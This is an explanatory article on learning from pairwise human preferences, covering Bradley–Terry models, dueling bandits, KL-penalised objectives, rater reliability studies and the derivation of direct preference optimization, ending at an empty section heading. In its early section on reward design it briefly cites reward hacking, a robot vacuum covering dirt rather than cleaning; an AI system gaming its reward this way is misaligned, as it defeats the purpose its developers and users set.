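# Learning from pairwise human preferences in reinforcement learning: training signals, choice of comparisons and exploration

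## The learning problem and its vocabulary

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a system on a person's choices between pairs of options. The system may be a robot that shows two ways of walking, or a language model that writes two answers to one question. A person picks the better of the two, and training shifts the system towards the behaviour people prefer. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on numerical scores, but here nobody scores either option. The approach is best known for its use in chatbots and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a standard way to fine-tune language models.

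### Ordinary reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner, called the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a scalar reward, a single number that scores what it just did. For a walking robot, the state might hold the angles and speeds of the joints, and an action would set the force of each motor. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a whole run. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks actions. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action available in each state.

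Each trajectory τ has a return, the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. The goal is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), the average of R(τ) over the trajectories that π produces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) starts from these definitions and then removes the reward.

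A language model fits this scheme, with the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action. The trajectory has only one step, so its return is the reward of the response.

### Why the reward is hard to write down

Everything above assumes that the reward function is given. Some tasks supply one, such as a win or loss in a game, or the number of seconds people wait for a lift. Others, such as summarizing a news article, have no obvious reward. Rewarding brevity would teach the agent to write something short, and rewarding overlap with the article's words would teach it to copy. Teaching a robot to walk naturally raises the same problem. Distance covered is easy to measure and is an adequate reward for a robot that can't yet walk, but a lurching robot can cover as much ground as one that walks naturally.

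Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the difficulty to four problems. The first is reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may simply cover the dirt up. Second, a reward has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and designers struggle to do both with one set of numbers. Third, some outcomes ought to carry an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms. Fourth, when a task has several aims, someone must decide how much each counts against the others, often without knowing the right weights. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give the example of researchers who trained a policy for medical treatment and scored the patient's death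 at −60, a figure with no basis in medicine.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert instead demonstrates the behaviour and an algorithm infers the reward behind it. This requires an expert who can do the task. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where the desired behaviour is specified for the swarm as a whole and no one knows what each robot should do. An expert can hardly write the reward or demonstrate the solution in that setting, but can still tell which of two demonstrations by the swarm went better.

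Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that absolute ratings are noisy and expensive to collect, and that people calibrate them differently, so one rater's 7 may be another's 5. People find it easier to say which of two options they prefer, and their answers are more consistent.

### One round with a language model

Preference-based reinforcement learning keeps the states, the actions and the policy, and puts a rater where the reward function was. A query is a pair of options that the learner shows to the rater. The rater's judgment is a pairwise comparison, and the stored result is a label. One round with a language model goes like this:

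1. A prompt comes in, say a request to summarise an article about a city's budget.
2. The model generates two responses. One opens with the rise in property tax, the other with a quotation from the mayor.
3. A rater reads both and prefers the one about the tax. The system stores the label.
4. A training step uses it. Most often the developer fits a reward model, a function that predicts a scalar reward for any response, so that winners get higher predictions than losers. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the predicted rewards.
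5. The updated model produces the next pair, for this prompt or another one.

Step 4 has alternatives. Wirth and colleagues explain that an algorithm can learn the policy directly from the labels, or learn a preference model that predicts the winner of a pair without scoring each option separately. A developer can also run the loop once, on a fixed batch of comparisons, so that no query depends on an earlier answer and none has to be chosen during training.

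### The Bradley–Terry model

To recover rewards from comparisons, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the two relate. The prevalent one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a hidden reward r and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ serves here as the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.368, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. When the options are whole trajectories, such as two stretches of walking, their returns replace r(A) and r(B).

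Fitting the model reverses the calculation and estimates the reward gap from the comparison results. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap that makes this record most probable is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. A reward model for text may be a neural network with billions of parameters, but training it follows the same principle and searches for the reward function that makes all the labels together most probable.

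The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, and comparisons can never fix the zero of the scale. The curve also flattens as the difference grows. The lower-reward option is preferred about seven times in a thousand comparisons when the gap is 5, and two or three times when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes a very large number of labels. This effect is called saturation, where the answer is nearly certain and gives little information about the size of the gap.

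The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's preferences place all options on a single scale, so it can't represent cycles in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Statisticians have derived the model in several ways, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes a proof that, by one explicit measure and under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons. Its simplicity is a good reason to use it by default, but isn't evidence that raters behave as it assumes.

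### Dueling bandits and regret

Much of the theory about choosing queries deals with one-step problems called bandits. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler must decide which of several arms to pull without knowing their payouts. In an ordinary bandit, the learner sees the payout after each pull. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms each round and finds out only which one wins.

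*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) was motivated by search engines, which cannot reliably measure how useful a list of results was to a user. A search engine can, however, interleave the results of two ranking methods in a single list and record which method's results get more clicks. Showing a user two chatbot responses poses a similar problem, except that the best response depends on the prompt. This version of the problem is called a contextual dueling bandit.

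The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost, over the whole of learning, by not having acted optimally. With two options on display there is more than one way to count the loss. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the two standard definitions for a single round:

average regret = r(best) − (r(A) + r(B)) / 2

weak regret = r(best) − the larger of r(A) and r(B)

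Suppose the best available response has a reward of 3 and the learner shows two responses worth 2 and 0. The average regret of the round is 2 and the weak regret is 1. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, and it suits a setting where the user takes the better option and ignores the other. The regret of the algorithm is the sum over all rounds. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, which means that this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the mean loss per round shrinks towards zero.

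Older papers measure regret in win probabilities instead. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, starts from the chance that the best option would beat a displayed one, minus one half. In the example, this is 0.23 for the response worth 2 and 0.45 for the response worth 0. Strong regret is the sum of the two figures, 0.68, and weak regret is the smaller one, 0.23. In Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, however, strong regret is the larger of the two figures, so anyone comparing regret across papers has to check the definition first.

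Every bandit learner must balance exploitation, which means showing the options that look best so far, against exploration, which means trying uncertain ones to find out more. A learner that only exploits may never return to an excellent option that lost its first comparison by bad luck, while one that only explores keeps showing people poor options long after it has the data to avoid them. The balance is harder to strike when the feedback comes from comparisons. An ordinary bandit learner that settles on the arm that looks best still observes that arm's reward at every pull, but a dueling learner that compares the arm with itself gets a fair coin flip, which, as Deb and colleagues note, carries no information. That comparison has zero regret if the arm is the best option, but repeating it can't reveal whether another arm is better.

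### The reference policy and the KL penalty

The training of language models adds one more piece to the objective. It starts from a model that already writes fluent text, the reference policy, written π_ref. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those the raters compared. A policy that drifts far from them can find responses with a high predicted reward that no reader would want. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and train the policy to maximise

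expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y that the new policy π generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old policy, π_ref, rarely gave.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Raising the probability of the better response to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.4. The divergence from the reference policy is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37, and the penalty is β times this. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, far less than the gain in reward. With β at 2, it is 0.74, so the policy does better staying at one half than making this move. A larger β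 therefore means that a given move away from the reference policy needs a larger gain in reward to be worthwhile.

### Interactions and questions

Learning from preferences requires both interactions with the environment and answers from people, and the two are counted separately. Sample complexity is the number of interactions needed, such as runs of the robot, moves in the simulator or responses from the language model. Query complexity is the number of questions people must answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only sample complexity, because the reward function scores every step without asking anyone.

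The number of runs an agent practises on can be far larger than the number a person judges. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, the robot tries out batches of candidate policies on its own, scores them with its current estimate of the expert's preferences, and demonstrates only the most promising one. The expert ranks that one, and the robot goes back to practising. The researchers wanted to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. A reward model makes the same division of labour possible elsewhere, since the agent can practise on runs that no person has judged.

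Bandit theory tends not to separate interactions from queries. Each round of a dueling bandit is both, so a bound on regret over T rounds covers both. Regret also penalizes poor options in every query. This suits a chatbot whose users see both responses and may lose patience with poor ones, which is the concern of Deb and colleagues. It is less suitable when the raters are paid staff who read bad responses as part of the job, because the number of labels then matters more than the quality of the options compared.

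### Origins

The statistics are much older than the machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to build a scale for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. People who compare the same two specimens on different occasions do not always make the same choice. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between specimens, placing two further apart the more often one was preferred to the other. His link function came from the normal distribution. In its simplest version, a gap of one unit gives a 76% chance of preference, close to the 73% of the logistic function. The origin of his scale was also arbitrary.

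Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in *Biometrika* in 1952, in a paper on the design of experiments subtitled "The method of paired comparisons" (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Bradley Terry model*). According to Bradley's *Paired Comparisons*, such methods came to be used mainly in food technology, marketing research and sport. Analysts in these fields wanted to rank a given set of items. The dueling bandit papers of 2009 added a learner that chooses its own comparisons and is penalized for bad ones.

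In 2011 two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which extended learning from preferences to tasks with many steps. They were Akrour's group, in its work with the robot and the expert, and Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. The next year the second group developed its work into a formal framework built on preferences between trajectories. Researchers soon began trying to reduce the number of questions they asked the expert. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues added a rule for choosing which behaviour to demonstrate next, and reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses in cancer treatment. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*,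 had an expert compare short runs of two policies from the same starting state, and selected the runs to minimise the number of queries. The term RLHF came later. Many papers trace it to the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, who still used the term preference-based reinforcement learning.

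## Checking what comparisons can reveal about a hidden reward

A set of scores is enough to work out the answer to every comparison. If a rater gives one summary a 7 and another a 4, we know the rater prefers the first. But we can't recover the scores from that preference alone, because it also fits scores of 7 and 6.9, or 2 and 1. Replacing scores with comparisons therefore loses information, and how much that matters depends on what the learner has to decide.

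### The missing constant

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. With a language model, the constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a query answer the same prompt. A reward model could add 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt, subtract 3 from the reward of every response to another, and fit all the labels equally well.

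This usually does no harm. The best response to a prompt stays the best, and adding a constant changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the trade-off with the KL penalty stays the same. But the learner can't tell whether any of the responses is good, because a label comparing two useless answers to a legal question looks the same as one comparing two excellent answers.

In tasks with many steps, though, the constant can change the best behaviour. Suppose a robot in a maze loses one point per step until it reaches the exit. Its best policy is to leave by the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the robot gains one point per step instead, and its best policy is never to leave. A rater who compares five-step stretches inside the maze would give the same answers in both cases, because the change adds 10 to every stretch's total.

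In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers about every pair would be enough to determine a reward that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one. They prove that the usual model, in which people compare the summed rewards of two stretches of behaviour, can be unidentifiable when runs differ in length.

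Knox and colleagues also doubt that people compare summed rewards. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, so it includes no penalty. In the second, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped, which brings a small penalty. Summed reward favours the first clip, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. This model passes their identifiability test, and it predicted people's choices in a grid-world task better than summed reward did. The two models make the same predictions when both runs start from the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions.

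### Why noisy answers help

Suppose a task has three possible outcomes. The worst is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the middle one is worth either 0.4 or 0.6. The learner can take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst, which is worth 0.5 on average. It should toss the coin if the middle outcome is worth 0.4 and take the middle outcome if it is worth 0.6.

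A rater who never makes a mistake prefers best to middle and middle to worst whether the middle outcome is worth 0.4 or 0.6, so the learner could not learn anything about the coin from even a million of this rater's answers. A Bradley–Terry rater prefers best to middle 65% of the time if the middle outcome is worth 0.4, and 60% of the time if it is worth 0.6. After 1,000 comparisons of that pair, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart. The learner can estimate how far apart two outcomes are in value from how often the rater makes mistakes, as Thurstone had noticed in 1927.

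One comparison between the coin toss itself and the middle outcome would also settle this. But raters usually see single runs or responses, and can't easily judge a set of probabilities over them.

Picking the best response to a single prompt requires only the order of the rewards. Their sizes also matter when actions have uncertain results, or when training uses a KL penalty, because gains in reward must then be balanced against movement away from the reference policy.

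### When no number of answers is enough

Wang, Liu and Jin turned this reasoning into two impossibility results in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). One concerns links whose slope has no positive lower bound, so that over some range of gaps the probability of being preferred barely changes or stays constant. Their example is the error-free rater, whose link jumps from 0 to 1 as the gap passes zero and is flat everywhere else. This rater's answers fit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middle and worst outcomes, but they also fit rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The coin toss is worth −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, while the middle outcome is worth 0 under both, so the learner can't know which action is optimal, however many questions it asks.

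In the other result the rater is noisy but the learner doesn't know the link function. Two candidate links are enough to defeat it. Say that raters prefer best to middle 70% of the time, middle to worst 80% and best to worst 90.3%. The logistic link explains these rates with gaps of 0.847 and 1.386. A link made of straight lines, with a slope of 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and about half that beyond it, explains them equally well with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. On a scale that runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the middle outcome then sits at 0.621 under the logistic link and at 0.6 under the other. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst falls between the two, so it is the wrong choice under the first link and the right choice under the second. (The proof as printed has the two chances the other way round, which makes the middle outcome better under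 both links. Exchanging them repairs it.)

The wrong choice in this example falls short of the best by only about 1% of the distance between worst and best. The lemma therefore shows that a guarantee is impossible without knowing the link, but it doesn't show how much harm a slightly wrong link does in practice. Wang and colleagues respond by assuming that the link is known and its slope stays above some positive number α over the range of possible gaps. The Bradley–Terry model meets the slope condition whenever rewards are bounded.

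Choices alone don't reveal the link, because the noise in a person's judgment is unobservable. Economists have turned to response times, since people decide faster when the options are further apart. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can identify preferences, even between options that nobody has yet compared, provided only that the noise is symmetric. This would be harder to apply to chatbots, because most of the time spent on a pair of long responses presumably goes into reading them.

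### Saturation

Even with the right link, some gaps are very expensive to measure. Let p be the probability that the rater prefers A, and let y be 1 if the rater does so and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the answer is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Under the logistic link, the slope of this expression with respect to the reward gap is simply y − p. The information that one answer carries about the gap, known as the Fisher information, is the average square of that slope:

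p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Getting the standard error down to 0.5 therefore takes about 4 / (p(1 − p)) comparisons.

| Reward gap | Chance that the worse option wins | Information per answer | Comparisons needed | Pairs of scores needed |
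|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 89 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 600 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 8 |

The last column assumes that the rater scores both options on the reward scale, with noise of variance 1 in each score. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of 2, so eight pairs bring the standard error down to 0.5 whatever the gap is. That number depends on the assumed noise. The Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a rater whose impression of each option varies with a variance of about 1.64, and scores with that much noise would need about 13 pairs. Comparisons of closely matched options would then be almost as informative as scores, and comparisons would be at a clear disadvantage only when the gap is large.

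At a large gap, the learner is in effect waiting for upsets, the rare occasions when the worse option wins. Each of the bottom three rows yields about four of them on average. All the other answers say only that the gap is large. (With so few upsets the formula is itself rough.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, explain that a learner's reward estimate may be far from the truth and still be hard to correct. If the estimated and true rewards both put A well ahead of B, both predict that A will win almost every time, so further comparisons of A with B hardly improve the estimate. Many older regret bounds for dueling bandits contain the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate that this value exceeds 22,000 when rewards lie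 between −5 and 5. The problem is worse in long tasks because rewards add up over the steps. The bound that Wang and colleagues prove on the number of queries contains 1/α², which can grow exponentially with the length of a run, though they conjecture that a finer analysis could remove this.

Choosing better pairs can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs. Suppose two options differ in reward by 10, and three others are evenly spaced between them. The learner can estimate the four gaps of 2.5 separately and add them up. About 230 comparisons of each neighbouring pair, some 900 in all, give the same standard error as 88,000 comparisons of the two extremes. Recent dueling bandit algorithms keep the exponential factor out of the main term of their regret by choosing pairs carefully.

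### How reliably people compare

The table assumes a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model. Published agreement rates give only a rough idea of how noisy real raters are, because two people may disagree when their tastes differ as well as through carelessness. Asking the same person twice gives a better estimate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 repeats. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, but with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance.

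If a person's two answers are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average information per label, p(1 − p), is half the share of changed answers. Here that gives 0.16, fairly close to the maximum of 0.25, even though the researchers chose pairs that differed substantially. Saturation is therefore unlikely to be a problem when people compare two competent answers from the same model. It is more likely to be a problem when one option is plainly bad.

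Agreement between raters varies with the task. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites earlier rates of 73–77% for summaries and 63% for judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was close to 80% on 300 prompts with a tie option. These rates don't show whether the same raters would have done better with scores. Testing that requires an experiment with both methods.

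Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a study with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for the comparisons when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

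The gain was much smaller for translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose the better of two. Choosing raised agreement from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the translators saw both versions side by side and also marked the errors, agreement reached 0.251 and 0.359. Seeing two options together seems to help most when the rater must also examine them closely.

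Agreement is also a weak measure because raters can agree on something irrelevant. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a language model produce legal work at three levels of quality, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. Fifty-one lawyers judged the work, using comparisons on some tasks and a rubric (a checklist that awards points) on others. The lawyers' comparisons favoured the better work 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores.

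But the better work was also longer. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, they estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, barely above the rubric. This adjustment may understate the comparisons' advantage over the rubric, because a legal memo may be longer because it covers more, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

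Comparisons are often quicker than ratings. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score. The difference is smaller when the ratings are simple. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people needed about 10 seconds per caption either way, much of it for reading. The researchers cite an earlier test with artworks as a sign that comparisons save more time when a task takes more thought. Total time also depends on how many labels a ranking needs. Fifty paintings need 50 ratings from each expert but form 1,225 pairs, of which Zhao and colleagues used half.

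### Position, length and ties

People seem less prone than AI judges to favour an option because of its position. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), three annotators judged each pair of answers about long videos and neither position had an advantage, although AI judges on the same task did favour one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and could not call a tie. Depending on the judge and the set-up, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different answers, in 24% to 53% of pairs. When Broukhim and colleagues showed people responses one after the other, the second received slightly higher ratings. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring either option, but the bias still makes the labels noisier.

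Length bias also varies between studies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the chosen responses in a set of human preferences averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a far weaker link between length and preference than the one among the lawyers. The bias also appears in ratings, as participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study gave longer responses higher scores. For AI judges, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparing answers is riskier than rating them separately, because placing two answers together magnifies unimportant differences in tone or style.

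A tie option lets raters report that they see no real difference, in which case the gap is probably small. About 18% of the usable judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were ties. But raters differ on when to call a tie. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an AI judge and native speakers of three languages chose the same winner 88–93% of the time when neither called a tie, and their disagreements were mostly about whether to call one. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for ties, so developers must discard them, count them as half a win for each side, or use an extension that gives ties their own probability.

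### When strength of preference adds information

Asking how much better one option is would help most where the winner is obvious, because a plain label adds little information there. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a deeper reason to ask. How consistently people choose one option over another shows how easily they can tell the two apart, which need not match how much they care about the difference. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a glaring spelling mistake to the same response with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from this consistency, so it treats the two improvements as equally important.

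The distinction matters when a model can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a training run on ordinary labels, and the model fit 27% of them worse at the end than at the start. They also prove that no algorithm limited to error-free comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always find the most preferred model, because such comparisons don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

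Their remedy is to ask raters what they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. One rater valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures at 6.34. Another pair, in which both answers defined "nuclear family" adequately, got 0.13. A model trained on these values predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain labels, but that comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. Models trained with the values also did better on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark for chatbots, which is better evidence. The money was hypothetical, and the method assumes that five dollars matter exactly five times as much as one.

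Comparisons alone don't put scores on a fixed scale, but ratings can. Zhao and colleagues anchored the comparisons to the 1–5 rating scale using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most. With these anchors, the scores from two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them.

Asking for more detail can add little time once a rater has read both options. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the passages they liked or disliked.

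## Training a policy from comparisons, and how it differs from training on scores

The older procedure for training a policy from labelled pairs fits a reward model to the raters' labels, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels. Both procedures assume the Bradley–Terry model and aim to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty.

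### Fitting a reward model and training against it

Developers of language models usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy and generates pairs of responses for raters to label.

The reward model is often a copy of the reference policy with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training looks for the weights that make the labels most probable, which means minimising the average of

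loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the winning response and y_l the losing one. Suppose the reward model currently gives 0.2 to the summary that a rater preferred and 0.5 to the other. It then puts the chance of the rater's choice at σ(−0.3), or 43%, and the loss is 0.85. The loss falls by about 0.57 per unit of extra gap, so a training step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. If the winner were already 3 ahead, the slope would be only 0.05 and the label would hardly change anything.

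A wider gap between the preferred response's score and the other's always fits a single label better, so the loss alone would let the gap grow without limit. Developers limit this by making only one pass through the data or by penalizing large weights. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a label on one prompt also changes the predictions for others. A limited set of labels can therefore train a model to score responses nobody has compared.

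The policy is then trained in a loop:

1. The policy generates a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores it.
3. The algorithm subtracts β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), this response's share of the KL penalty.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

Trial and error is necessary because a response is a sequence of separate word choices, and the algorithm can't adjust a word slightly to see how the reward changes. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it runs several large networks and generates new text throughout.

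### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective has an exact solution, which DPO relies on. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

Σ π(y) [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

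Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in round brackets is not a set of probabilities, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Let Z be its total, and divide by it to get a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π, π*) − ln Z. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

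In other words, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each result by their total, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers, so most of the probability goes to C. The expected reward is 0.7 under the reference policy, 1.35 with β at 1 and 1.76 with β at 0.5. The divergence from the reference policy is 0.32 with β at 1 and 0.92 with β at 0.5.

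Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the policy's probabilities. When β is 1, it multiplies each of the three products and their total by e¹⁰, so the factor cancels when each product is divided by the total.

### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this formula in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, the policy reveals the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

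r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

In the example with β at 1, the first term is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. Adding ln Z, which is 1.03, to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Calculating Z for a language model would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

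P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β ln(π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

This is the chance of a label in terms of the best policy alone. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and choose the π that makes the labels most probable:

DPO loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the reward-model loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this term an implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution excludes no reward function, because any reward function can be put in this form by shifting it by a constant for each prompt.

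Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β × σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner). At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of β/2. When the winner's implicit reward is 3 higher than the loser's, the weight is about 0.05β, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly. In practice, a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

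DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same ideal solution, but they can behave differently on a finite set of labels. The DPO loss depends on the policy's probabilities for the two compared responses only through their ratio, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged and moves the lost probability to responses that nobody has compared. A reward model at least scores those responses, though the scores may be wrong.

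Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to one written by a person 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the reference summary 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

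Another test used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO's shortfall when trained on the true reward came from poor optimisation, not from errors in a learned reward model. A better reinforcement learning algorithm might close the gap.

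### The 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games

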